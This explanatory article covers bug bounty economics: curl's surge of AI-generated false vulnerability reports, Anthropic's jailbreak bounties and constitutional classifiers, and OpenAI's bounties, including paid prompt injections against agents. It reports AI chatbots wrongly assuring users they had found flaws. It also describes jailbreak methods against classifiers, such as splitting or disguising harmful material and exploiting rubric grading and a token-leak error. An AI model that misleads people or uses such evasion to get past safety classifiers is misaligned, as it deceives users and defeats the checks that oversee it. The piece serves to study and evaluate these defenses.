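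Flaws in hardware may have no complete fix. In June 2026 the Spanish company Paradigm Shift published a flaw in the boot ROM of Apple's A12 and A13 chips. The boot ROM is the first code a phone runs, and it is permanently built into the chip, so an update can't rewrite it. MacRumors' *Lawsuit Filed After Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Hit* (2026) calls the flaw unpatchable. The chips date from 2018 and 2019, and Apple reserves its top rewards for attacks on its latest hardware, so a finder had relatively little to gain from reporting it.

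Magnet Forensics sued Paradigm Shift and a former contractor, Mario Del Gaudio, who had spent months working on the flaw. Both companies sell hacking tools to governments (The Star, *iPhone hacking firm sues ex-worker over alleged theft of secrets*, 2026). Magnet alleged that Del Gaudio had passed on its secrets, and complained that publication of the flaw had drawn Apple's attention and made the tool less valuable to its customers, according to Antipov's *Уязвимость в iPhone нашли не для того, чтобы закрыть* (2026). If Magnet's account is right, at least one company had known about the flaw for some time and found a use for it without telling Apple.

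The boot ROM flaw was a specific mistake that Apple can avoid in new chips. Spectre, a group of weaknesses that researchers revealed in January 2018, instead comes from the way modern processors save time by guessing which instructions they will need and running them early. Removing that feature would make computers much slower, so chip and software makers have added partial defenses, and researchers have kept finding new variants. A bounty can pay for each variant, but the underlying weakness will remain as long as processors work this way.

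## curl and the surge of AI-assisted reports

Like Log4j, curl is free software that runs inside many other products. It transfers data over the internet, as a command-line tool or as a library that other programs use. Its developers estimate that phones, cars, televisions and servers hold about 30 billion copies. The project ran its own bounty program from April 2019 to January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, who has led curl for almost 30 years, wrote about the bounty program in detail, including the reports that wasted his team's time.

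### A cheap bounty and a few good hunters

curl ran the bounty on HackerOne and at first paid a few hundred dollars per flaw out of donations. The Internet Bug Bounty, a HackerOne program that rewards flaws in widely used open-source software, later took over the payments. It also gave curl 20% of the money for each flaw, so the project earned something whenever someone found a mistake in it. A low-severity flaw paid about $500, a medium one $2,500 and a high one almost $5,000.

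curl's bug bounty program received 477 reports in its first five and a half years. The security team confirmed 73 of them, about 15%, as vulnerabilities and another 92 as ordinary bugs. Nearly all the rest were neither. Only three of the vulnerabilities were high severity, and none was critical. The rewards went to 27 people. Harry Sintonen earned $29,620 for 25 flaws, more than a third of the total paid.

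Before it closed, the bounty paid out a little over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. The Stack, a technology news site, found that curl's HackerOne page showed only $16,300 in payments, presumably because the Internet Bug Bounty had paid most of the rewards separately. Even the higher total was a low price for that many vulnerabilities, and curl depended heavily on a few specialists to find them.

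### When bad reports became hard to recognize

Two-thirds of the early reports were worthless, but they did little harm. Some people ran a scanner over curl's website and demanded a reward for "exposed" files that were already public. The team could usually reject such reports within minutes.

Language models made bad reports harder to dismiss. In May 2025 someone reported a new attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's transfer protocol, and included a demonstration and the output of a debugging tool. Stenberg said in a conference talk that the report named a function that did not exist in curl, that the debugger output was fake, and that he had wasted far too much time on it (recounted in Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

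By July 2025, about a fifth of that year's submissions were what curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, called AI slop, meaning careless machine-written reports. Others looked as if a person had written them but were just as wrong. The share of reports that the team confirmed as vulnerabilities fell from above 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025.

If checking a report takes a total of two hours of work, then at 15% validity the curl team has to check an average of 6.7 reports to find one real flaw, which takes about 13 hours. At 5%, it has to check 20 reports, which takes 40 hours. At the $75 an hour used earlier for an imaginary browser engineer, the cost of triage for each real flaw rises from about $1,000, slightly less than the average reward, to $3,000, more than twice the average reward.

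Two hours may be too low. Stenberg wrote that each report occupied three or four people for at least half an hour and sometimes as long as three hours, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. He has worked on curl full time since 2019, but some of the other six team members might have only three hours a week for it, which one convincing false report could use up.

The average also doesn't reflect how convincing the false reports are, which affects how long they take to disprove. At 5% validity, 19 false reports arrive for every real flaw. If the team can recognize each one in five minutes, all 19 take about an hour and a half. If each takes two hours, they take 38 hours. The curl team was getting false reports that took real work to disprove.

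### Remedies that did not work

In May 2025 curl began asking everyone who submitted a report whether they had used AI, and banning anyone who sent slop. Stenberg's announcement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, said curl had not yet received a valid security report made with AI help. After three or four reports, people stopped admitting they had used AI. Banned users could open a new account the next day. HackerOne lowers a hunter's reputation score for worthless reports, but newcomers have no reputation to lose. Stenberg also mocked the worst reports in public, which helped a little.

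Stenberg came to suspect that the bounty payments were attracting junk reports. In *The curl bug-bounty ends on January 31, 2026*, Stenberg (2026) told the project's mailing list on January 26 that payments would stop at the end of the month. According to curl's new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith."

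Bounty money can't be the whole explanation for curl's surge in reports. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their report numbers had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg acknowledged that he did not know why curl was more affected.

### What happened after the payments stopped

On February 4, Stenberg posted that ending the bounty might not make much difference. The project had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. By the time he announced a return to HackerOne, the flow of reports had shrunk substantially, but this may be partly because some senders hadn't found the new address. GitHub's system sent whole reports by email and gave the team no way to publish rejected ones. On March 1, curl returned to HackerOne, still without paying for reports.

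Then reports started to arrive faster than ever, and most were good. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem.

| Period | Reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | About 6 a month | About 15% | Yes |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% | Yes |
| April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15% to 16% | No |
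| Late May 2026 | More than one a day | Not stated | No |

Language models improved over the same months as the quality of reports, and are a more likely cause of the improvement than the end of the bounty. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they were seeing the same trend, and those projects had not all just closed a bounty. His poll was informal, and people with the problem were more likely to answer it. Removing the reward may still have kept some careless senders away.

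The surge also shows that people will send large numbers of useful reports unpaid if finding flaws is easy enough. An audience member at the February talk said that security reports had risen by 600% at a project that had never offered a bounty.

Now that more than 15% of reports are valid again, triage is back to about 13 hours per real flaw, at two hours per report. But the total workload has grown. At one report a day, triage takes 730 hours a year, about two-fifths of a full-time job, and confirms around 57 vulnerabilities that somebody then has to fix. Reports also arrive unevenly. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, an email to followers of the project, that 18 had come in within 24 hours, as many as curl used to receive in two months.

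### Charging people to submit a report

Aron Laszka, Mingyi Zhao and Jens Grossklags had studied the underlying problem ten years earlier, in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (2016). Hunters spend their own time checking a finding before they send it, but the organization bears most of the burden of a false report. Hunters therefore check less than they would if they bore that burden themselves. The researchers used an economic model to compare two common remedies, shutting out hunters with poor records and limiting how many reports each hunter may send. They also proposed an incentive scheme that would let hunters with different abilities choose how much checking to do.

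With AI, a person can now produce a detailed report in minutes, but an expert still needs hours to check it.

A submission fee makes the sender pay part of that cost. Suppose the bounty is *b*, the fee is *f*, and the organization refunds the fee for valid reports. If *q* is the chance that a report is valid, sending it pays on average when

$$q \times b > (1 - q) \times f, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{f}{b + f}$$

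With a $500 bounty and a $20 fee, the threshold is 3.8%. The table shows the average gain per report, before counting the reporter's time, for a careless reporter whose findings have a 2% chance of being real and a careful one whose findings have a 50% chance.

| Reporter | No fee | $20, refunded if valid | $20, never refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless (2%) | $10 | −$9.60 | −$10 |
| Careful (50%) | $250 | $240 | $230 |

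Without a fee, someone who sends 100 careless reports can expect to earn $1,000, and the maintainers spend 200 hours checking them. A small fee turns that expected profit into a loss and hardly affects careful reporters.

This calculation assumes reporters know their own chances. Many people who sent curl bad reports sincerely believed a chatbot that told them they had found a serious flaw, and someone who is 90% sure will pay $20. The fee needed also rises with the prize. curl offered up to $10,000 for a critical flaw, which Stenberg said was why every reporter claimed to have found one. The refundable fee would have to exceed $200 to deter someone who thinks they have a 2% chance of winning $10,000.

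A fee that high would exclude many of the people a bounty is meant to reach, especially students, hunters in poor countries and people without an international payment card. It would also deter anyone who found a flaw by accident and only wanted to warn the maintainers. Careful hunters could lose money on duplicates unless the organization refunded those too.

Stenberg rejected a fee partly because it would exclude people with real findings, and partly because collecting small payments from around the world, and handling refunds and disputes, would create more work. A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 and paying back $20 for a real bug, so that only people with a better than even chance of being right could expect to gain. Now that curl pays nothing, people would be risking their own money to help the project, even if the fee were refundable.

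A refundable fee also gives the organization a reason to reject reports, because it keeps the fee for each one it rejects. Hunters already complain about unfair decisions. Firedancer, a software project for the Solana blockchain, chose a non-refundable fee in 2026, which removes that conflict of interest but also charges hunters whose reports are valid. A non-refundable fee is easier to justify where rewards are large, since it is then a small part of what a successful hunter earns.

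### Other programs close or add barriers

In March 2026 HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* thought the growing number of fairly good reports had contributed to the decision, and said curl had been slightly ahead. If he is right, the fund stopped for almost the opposite reason that curl's bounty did. A program can reject false reports without paying, but a fund that pays for every real flaw will run short if they become easy to find.

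Google had a reason closer to curl's, invalid automated submissions, when it closed its open-source program to reports of product flaws on October 1.

HackerOne has also introduced identity checks and automated closing of reports. The checks make it harder for a banned person to return under a new name, which was one of curl's main problems, but they also deter hunters with good reasons to stay anonymous. Automated closing saves the most work, but a program that wrongly closes a real report may never learn of the mistake. Apple's cap on open reports saves time too, but as Bynario's case showed, it restricts productive finders as much as careless ones.

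### Useful reports from AI

Five months after Stenberg said he had never seen a valid AI-assisted report, his team finished working through 809 possible problems that two AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle, had found in curl. About 15% were real and led to about 120 fixes, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. That counts ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities. By the same measure, about 35% of the bounty's early reports had been real, so the tools were less accurate than curl's human reporters had once been. But the tools' findings came from people who went on working with the project.

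Stenberg (2026) estimated in *curl up 2026 summary* that, by May 2026, Aisle, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to 200 to 300 fixes in eight to ten months, perhaps a dozen or more of them for vulnerabilities. The tools could detect code that did not match its comments, check curl's assumptions about other libraries, and examine code for systems on which the team could not run its usual analyzers.

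That month Stenberg also received the results of a scan of curl by Mythos, a model that Anthropic had at first withheld from the public because of its skill at finding flaws. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of review, the curl team accepted one, of low severity. Three described behavior that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mainly marketing. He also acknowledged that many of the easier bugs had already been found with the earlier tools and fixed, so Mythos faced a harder test.

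Later evidence was more favorable to Anthropic. On September 15 one of its employees, Luna Tong, used the company's new OSS Scanner to find curl's first high-severity flaw since October 2023. When a user uploaded a file to a malicious server, the server could make curl use memory it had already freed and, in rare conditions, run code on the user's computer. Stenberg thought a crash much more likely, but he brought the next release forward by two weeks. In November the same scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four, so nearly all were real problems but few were security flaws.

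Other AI systems have had more success by checking their findings before reporting them. XBOW, which later won $250,000 from Google for a Chrome exploit, reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking in mid-2025 after submitting about 1,060 reports. XBOW said it confirmed its findings with automatic tests, which could, for example, load a web page in a browser to see whether an attacker's script ran. The company's staff then reviewed each report before sending it. Google took a similar approach with Big Sleep, an AI system that searches for unknown flaws. In August 2025, Google announced 20 vulnerabilities that Big Sleep had found and reproduced itself. An expert checked each report before Google sent it.

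Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source projects access to Mythos, has made the largest claim, of 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. That total means little unless it is clear who confirmed the flaws and judged their severity. The curl team accepted only one of five vulnerabilities that Mythos had labeled confirmed. Of the OSS Scanner's 45 claims, only one was rated above low severity, and the team lowered that rating. These rates shouldn't be applied to all of Glasswing, because few projects had already been through as many AI scans as curl. According to a reader's comment on Stenberg's April post, Mozilla fixed 271 defects in Firefox 150 after getting access to Mythos.

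### Finding, checking or fixing

By November 2026 curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities since January, almost as many as its bounty had produced in nearly seven years. The 81 came from all sources, including scans that the project had invited, so the two totals aren't strictly comparable. Still, minor flaws in curl are no longer difficult to find. Severe ones remain rare, and only one of the year's vulnerabilities had been rated high severity by mid-October. A bounty for exceptional finds still makes sense, but curl no longer needs to pay for every low-severity flaw because it now gets these reports for free, in quantities it can barely handle.

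Checking reports has become the more urgent problem. A model can produce a convincing argument that an odd combination of settings is dangerous, but a maintainer has to decide whether any real program would use it. curl can't ignore minor flaws either. Real vulnerabilities receive an entry in CVE, the public catalog of known flaws. If curl refused to issue an entry, the finder could appeal and another organization would issue it. The project has instead become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability.

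AI has made some of the checking easier because most reports now come with a working demonstration of the flaw. Producing one used to be among the hardest parts of a hunter's job. Stenberg asks reporters to begin with a short explanation in their own words, partly to test whether they understand the flaw.

AI has been slower to speed up fixing bugs than finding them. In February Stenberg said AI-proposed patches were never good. By November a few of the OSS Scanner's patches were almost exactly right, but most still needed a person to work out the proper fix. Eleven of the 41 real problems in that batch were still open when he wrote about it. For each vulnerability, the team also has to find out which versions it affects, write a public advisory and look for similar mistakes in the surrounding code. Very few reporters help with any of this. Whenever curl publishes a fix, other researchers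 use AI to search it for gaps, which produces more reports.

curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July so they could recover. At the end of the month they knew of no harm from the pause, although an attack could have gone unnoticed. Since October 26 they have asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, hoping that more volunteers will help assess and fix them. This gives up the main protection of coordinated disclosure, because attackers can read about a flaw before users have the fix. Stenberg accepts that risk for minor flaws and sees no other way to cope.

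Even a finished fix may not reach the people who need it. In 2026 the IT staff of a large US power infrastructure company found an old, vulnerable copy of curl's library on a Windows computer and asked the project to update it. Stenberg had to refuse because another application had installed the file, and only that application's maker could replace it safely.

It is unclear how long the surge will last. A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers, replied to Stenberg's April post that the new tools were clearing a backlog of bugs, some more than ten years old, and that reports should eventually become rarer. Stenberg answered that developers keep adding new bugs and that the tools keep improving. curl's releases don't yet show a decline. Stenberg (2026) noted in *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026* that the June version fixed a then-record 18 vulnerabilities. The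 next version fixed nine, and the October version fixed 22.

More paid maintainers would help with checking reports and fixing bugs, and curl sells support contracts that fund such work. The project promised to keep helping paying customers during the July closure, which gave worried companies a reason to sign up, but none did.

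## Anthropic's bounties for universal jailbreaks

curl's team can settle many disputes about a flaw by running the code. A company that pays for jailbreaks first has to decide how much harmful help a model must give before a report counts, and that decision largely determines whether anyone wins. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run bounties for universal jailbreaks since 2024. They have mostly concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

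### Why one harmful answer is not enough

Making such a weapon takes many steps, and a person without training would need help with most of them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, argue that a jailbreak gives a novice serious help only if it works reliably, covers the great majority of the novice's questions, and produces detailed, correct instructions. Someone who gets one dangerous answer followed by nine refusals still lacks most of the process, and may be unable to tell whether that answer is right.

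Sharma and colleagues, who mostly worked at Anthropic, illustrated this with a simple model in which every step has to succeed. They assumed that a novice completes a step 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. An unguarded model always gives a full answer. Based on the results of their most successful tester, they assumed that a guarded model gives a full answer for 60% of the steps and half the detail for the rest. The chance of completing one step with the guarded model is then

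$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

Over ten steps, the novice succeeds about 60% of the time with the unguarded model and 7% with the guarded one. Over 50 steps, the chances fall to about 8% and 1 in 470,000.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that one failed step ends the attempt. If the novice noticed each failure and retried that step once with the same odds, the chance of completing ten steps with the guarded model would be 58%. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real people can recover from some errors by asking again, and they present their calculation only as an illustration. The calculation still explains why Anthropic cares more about a technique that works on many questions than about a single bad answer.

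In *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new technique that could get a model to answer a set number of harmful questions. The company already ran a private bounty for safety problems in its released models, and the new one covered safeguards it had not yet released.

### The 2024 prototype

The safeguards were a pair of classifiers. One screened the user's prompt, and the other screened the model's reply as it appeared and could cut it off. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model had written from what the company calls a constitution, a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The list might allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

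Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people through HackerOne. It counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 prompts and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times. Participants knew how the system was built and had to extract answers to ten forbidden questions. For most of the program, they could revise each report once after learning which answers had passed.

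No participant got acceptable answers to all ten questions. Participants sent 113 reports, and Anthropic set aside 28 of them, mostly because they did not apply or concerned the wrong subject. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, nearly all for partial successes.

The often-quoted figure of more than 3,000 hours of testing is the low end of an estimate. Sharma and colleagues calculated the hours from usage logs and checked them against a survey of participants. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. At the central estimate, participants earned about $20 an hour on average.

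The jailbreak in one report did seem to get answers to every question. Anthropic traced this to a software error that let through up to 128 tokens, or about a hundred words, after the classifier had flagged a reply, and did not count the report as a universal jailbreak because the classifier itself had worked. That is a fair conclusion about the classifier, but an attacker could exploit a failure in any part of the system.

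The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A system that refused everything would be impossible to jailbreak, so a result from one that refuses nearly half of requests is weak evidence about a product people would use. Anthropic then built a version focused on chemical weapons that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, a model with these classifiers blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. However, the automated attacks could not adapt to the new classifiers as a person would. Some legitimate users would also still have noticed the difference, because the classifiers wrongly flagged about 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions.

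### How Anthropic grades an answer

To grade answers, Anthropic first puts each forbidden question to an unguarded version of the model, which it has trained to help with anything. A language model turns the information that recurs in the unguarded model's answers into a checklist, called a rubric. Another language model compares the participant's answer with the rubric and awards points for matches. In the 2024 round, an answer passed if it scored at least half as many points as the average unguarded answer.

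Sharma and colleagues published an example with a 12-point rubric. One unguarded answer scored 10, and a participant needed 5 to pass. Two participants asked about harmless subjects that involved similar laboratory methods, and their submissions scored 5 and 8 without mentioning the dangerous substance. Other participants gained points with very long answers that happened to match more of the rubric.

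Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful participants had mainly exploited the grading rather than defeated the classifiers. That conclusion favors Anthropic, but the published examples support it, and they also show that a response can receive a passing score without providing dangerous help.

A rubric can also give too much credit for wrong answers, because it checks for expected details and not for whether the whole procedure would work. Jailbreaks often make a model less capable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 using difficult science questions, and the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. A novice who followed a jailbroken model's instructions might therefore get less help than the rubric score implied. The difference between the two jailbreaks also suggests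 that attackers could find others that reduce the model's capability less.

The results depend heavily on how much detail Anthropic requires for a pass. In the 2024 round, nine reports passed more than six questions when answers needed half the detail of an unguarded answer, but none passed more than five when Sharma and colleagues required a similar level of detail.

The number of questions a jailbreak must answer matters just as much. If a technique has an 80% chance of getting an acceptable answer to each question, then in a single attempt at eight questions it will get at least six about 80% of the time, but all eight only about 17% of the time. A company that required six would probably call it a universal jailbreak, and one that required all eight probably would not, even though the technique would help a user equally in both cases. Anthropic has since acknowledged that there is no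 agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity.

### A week open to the public

From February 3 to 10, 2025, anyone could try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers for chemical weapons content. The challenge had eight levels, each with one forbidden question. It began without a prize, but on the third day Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

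Anthropic's own account, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Exactly 339 people also passed the first level, so the participant count may leave out people who tried without passing any level. Early in the week, a fault in the interface let some users advance without jailbreaking the model, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*.

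Nobody legitimately passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had used a universal jailbreak. It called another entrant's technique borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions and the entrant had to supply parts of the answer to the last one. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* says the other two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, including $25,000 that it had not promised.

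The automatic grader, a Claude model, made some mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, rising to 10% for the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that running the grader again would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions. Anthropic regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth, and neither became a winner.

Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and update its defenses. Both points are reasonable, but a real attacker can also work for months and doesn't have to tell Anthropic about a success. After a few thousand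 hours of combined effort, outsiders broke classifiers that had an acceptable refusal rate.

### What the May 2025 round found

Anthropic (2025) announced another private round, which ran until May 18 and offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company was preparing to introduce ASL-3, a set of stricter protections that its policy requires for models that could help people make such weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* says the measures target help with long, end-to-end weapons work. Besides the bounty, the company's plan included monitoring, access limits, threat intelligence and rapid responses to new jailbreaks.

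When the round ended, Anthropic announced the next one but gave no results. Cunningham and colleagues probably include them in their 2026 paper. The paper does not name the round, but it covers testing on the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the lowest maximum reward in the testing it describes was $25,000. They report that participants testing classifiers on that model found four jailbreaks that got it to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Participants estimated that finding one took an average of 27 hours.

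Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, says instead that a bounty found one universal jailbreak of the first generation. It may refer only to the public challenge in February. Even so, reading only the summary would give a better impression of those classifiers than the paper supports.

The successor program began on May 22, alongside the launch of Claude Opus 4 with the new protections. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude 4 You* that FAR.AI, an outside research group, had found a simple universal jailbreak of these protections in a six-hour test. FAR.AI may have used a different standard for "universal", so its six hours can't be compared directly with the 27-hour average. But the result suggests that a capable specialist can sometimes find a jailbreak within a day that would take a bounty program weeks to find.

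### Testing the newer classifiers

The first classifiers checked the prompt and the reply separately. Attackers exploited this by splitting up or disguising harmful material so that neither the prompt nor the reply looked dangerous by itself. Anthropic's next classifier checked the two together. The company then reduced the computation needed by checking every conversation with a small classifier and passing only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. In the latest version, the first check uses signals from inside the model.

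Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions. They call a jailbreak a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer at least six of the eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Classifier system | Model protected | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Answered all eight | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompt and reply | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 18.7 |
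| Prompt and reply together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 8.8 |
| Two stages | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 8.8 |
| Two stages, using internal signals | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 5.1 |

Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the latest system in about 1,736 hours of testing, and it took 30 hours to find. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged only 0.05% of requests. People could actually use a system with so few flags, which makes this result much more useful than the 2024 one.

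The trend in the last column doesn't show that the fourth system is stronger than the third. If the fourth were as weak as the third, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. Assuming that finds occur at random, there would be a 48% chance of seeing no more than one. If the fourth were as weak as the first, that chance would be about 12%. Some improvement over the first system seems likely, especially as Anthropic had by then raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and given participants sample questions with their rubrics.

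The third system also shows how much results can depend on who is searching. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts without getting answers to all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks, using substantial effort and automated tools. From the bounty alone, Anthropic would have overestimated the system's robustness.

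The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak of the latest system also depends on the definition. Early in the paper, Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a subject. The one high-risk vulnerability could meet that definition, since it worked on at least six of eight questions, but their headline result counts only jailbreaks that work on all eight.

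### The terms of the continuing program

Anthropic now accepts reports year-round from people it has approved. As of March 2026, it offered up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that produced detailed answers to a set of questions about biological threats, according to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Participants get free access to a copy of the company's most advanced model with its current classifiers. Anthropic uses an internal rubric to set rewards on a sliding scale, so a partial success can still earn a reward.

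Participants must sign a nondisclosure agreement. They can say that the program exists and that they took part, but they need permission to reveal a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it. They also can't discuss the questions, the classifiers or the models. Google's Chrome bounty, by contrast, lets researchers publish a flaw once Google has fixed it.

Anthropic has good reason to keep the jailbreaks themselves secret. A technique that no longer works on Claude might still work on another company's model, whose users and developers would have had no warning. This risk does not justify withholding the number of participants, reports and successful jailbreaks, which would help outsiders judge the safeguards without helping attackers. Anthropic published such figures for the 2024 prototype and the February challenge, but not for the May 2025 round, whose results readers have to infer.

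Anthropic also decides by its "sole criteria and discretion" whether a jailbreak reveals enough to earn a reward. Software makers usually judge reports too, as Netscape did in 1995, but it is easier to agree on whether an exploit takes over a computer than on whether a model's answer is detailed enough. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because a universal jailbreak is evidence against safeguards that its policy requires. Its record suggests some fairness. It gave participants feedback on each answer in 2024, and in February 2025 it paid two entrants whose jailbreaks it did not consider universal or even borderline universal. An independent grader would still make its results more convincing.

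A set of eight or ten questions can give a misleading picture of a whole subject. In the 2024 round, four reports got an acceptable answer to the hardest question and more than 30 got one to the easiest, so replacing one hard question with an easy one could change whether anyone succeeded. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered, and Anthropic later replaced four of its eight questions. But participants can't ask outside experts whether the questions are realistic, because the agreement forbids sharing the list.

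The bounty also tests only conversations that the classifiers screen. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where people rated Claude's answers for training. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and would not have needed a jailbreak to get past the classifiers. A bounty participant using the normal service could not have discovered this gap.

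Whether $35,000 is enough depends on the chance of winning it. For someone who finds a universal jailbreak in 27 hours, it comes to about $1,300 an hour. But participants spent 1,736 hours on the latest system without finding one. If the next hour had produced a universal jailbreak, the full reward would have averaged about $20 per hour across all participants' work. Partial rewards and free access to the model make the offer slightly better, and many hunters value learning almost as much as money. Still, Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that better incentives might lead participants to find stronger attacks. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) raised the company's reward for a universal jailbreak in biology from $25,000 to $50,000.

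## OpenAI's three bounties and how AI developers set scope

OpenAI runs three bounty programs. The oldest pays for flaws in its software. Another, opened in March 2026, pays for ways to make its products act against their users. The biology program pays for universal jailbreaks, which the other two exclude. Google and Microsoft set similar limits in their own bounties. They pay for an attack that steals a user's email, but not for one that only makes a chatbot give its user dangerous advice.

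### Ordinary flaws in OpenAI's software

OpenAI opened its security bounty on Bugcrowd on April 11, 2023, with rewards from $200 to $20,000 (OpenAI, 2023). In The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*, Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd called the first response "noisy". The program drew many people who might not otherwise have joined a bounty, and they were not yet finding critical flaws.

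OpenAI evidently expected newcomers to submit whatever they had gotten ChatGPT to write. Its early rules on Bugcrowd told them in capital letters to stop and read the next section without skimming. That section excluded jailbreaks, malicious code written by the model, and output that only appeared to reveal a secret. OpenAI would pay for model output only if it had a directly verifiable effect on the security of one of its services. The rules also excluded running code inside ChatGPT's Python sandbox, which is a feature of the product. Hunters who thought they had escaped the sandbox had to include details identifying the machine their code had reached.

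The program had rewarded 209 submissions by March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025), and 409 vulnerabilities a year later, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That is about 105 a year for the first two years and 200 in the third. At the start of the third year, OpenAI raised the maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000, as it announced in *Security on the path to AGI*. The higher maximum may have contributed to the increase, but OpenAI was also releasing more products for hunters to attack, and AI tools were making flaws easier to find.

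On November 2, 2026, OpenAI raised its rewards again. The midpoints of its ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. A critical flaw in a core product can now earn $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one $100,000. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* lists a multiplier of 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. A third bonus rewards loyalty to the program. OpenAI's example of a maximum payment, $171,925, implies that the top loyalty multiplier is also 1.15:

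$$\$100{,}000 \times 1.30 \times 1.15 \times 1.15 = \$171{,}925$$

Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* gives another of OpenAI's examples, a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. The payment rises from $6,500 to $51,577, which is the $30,000 base with the same three bonuses. A newcomer who found the flaw in an older feature and proved it well would get $34,500, still more than five times the old amount.

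Punto Informatico describes OpenAI's earlier rewards as low compared with those of competitors, and reports that the security firm Parameter Labs received only $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats. The new rates apply to reports that were still awaiting a decision. OpenAI will also top up bounties it paid in the previous 30 days, so hunters who reported promptly do not receive less than those who waited.

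### Paying for hijacked agents

The safety bounty covers harm that does not require a conventional software flaw. Much of it concerns *agents*, AI systems that act for a user by browsing websites, running programs or sending messages. OpenAI (2026) will pay for a prompt injection that makes a victim's agent do something harmful or leak private information. The bounty also covers connections made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside tools and data. The top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

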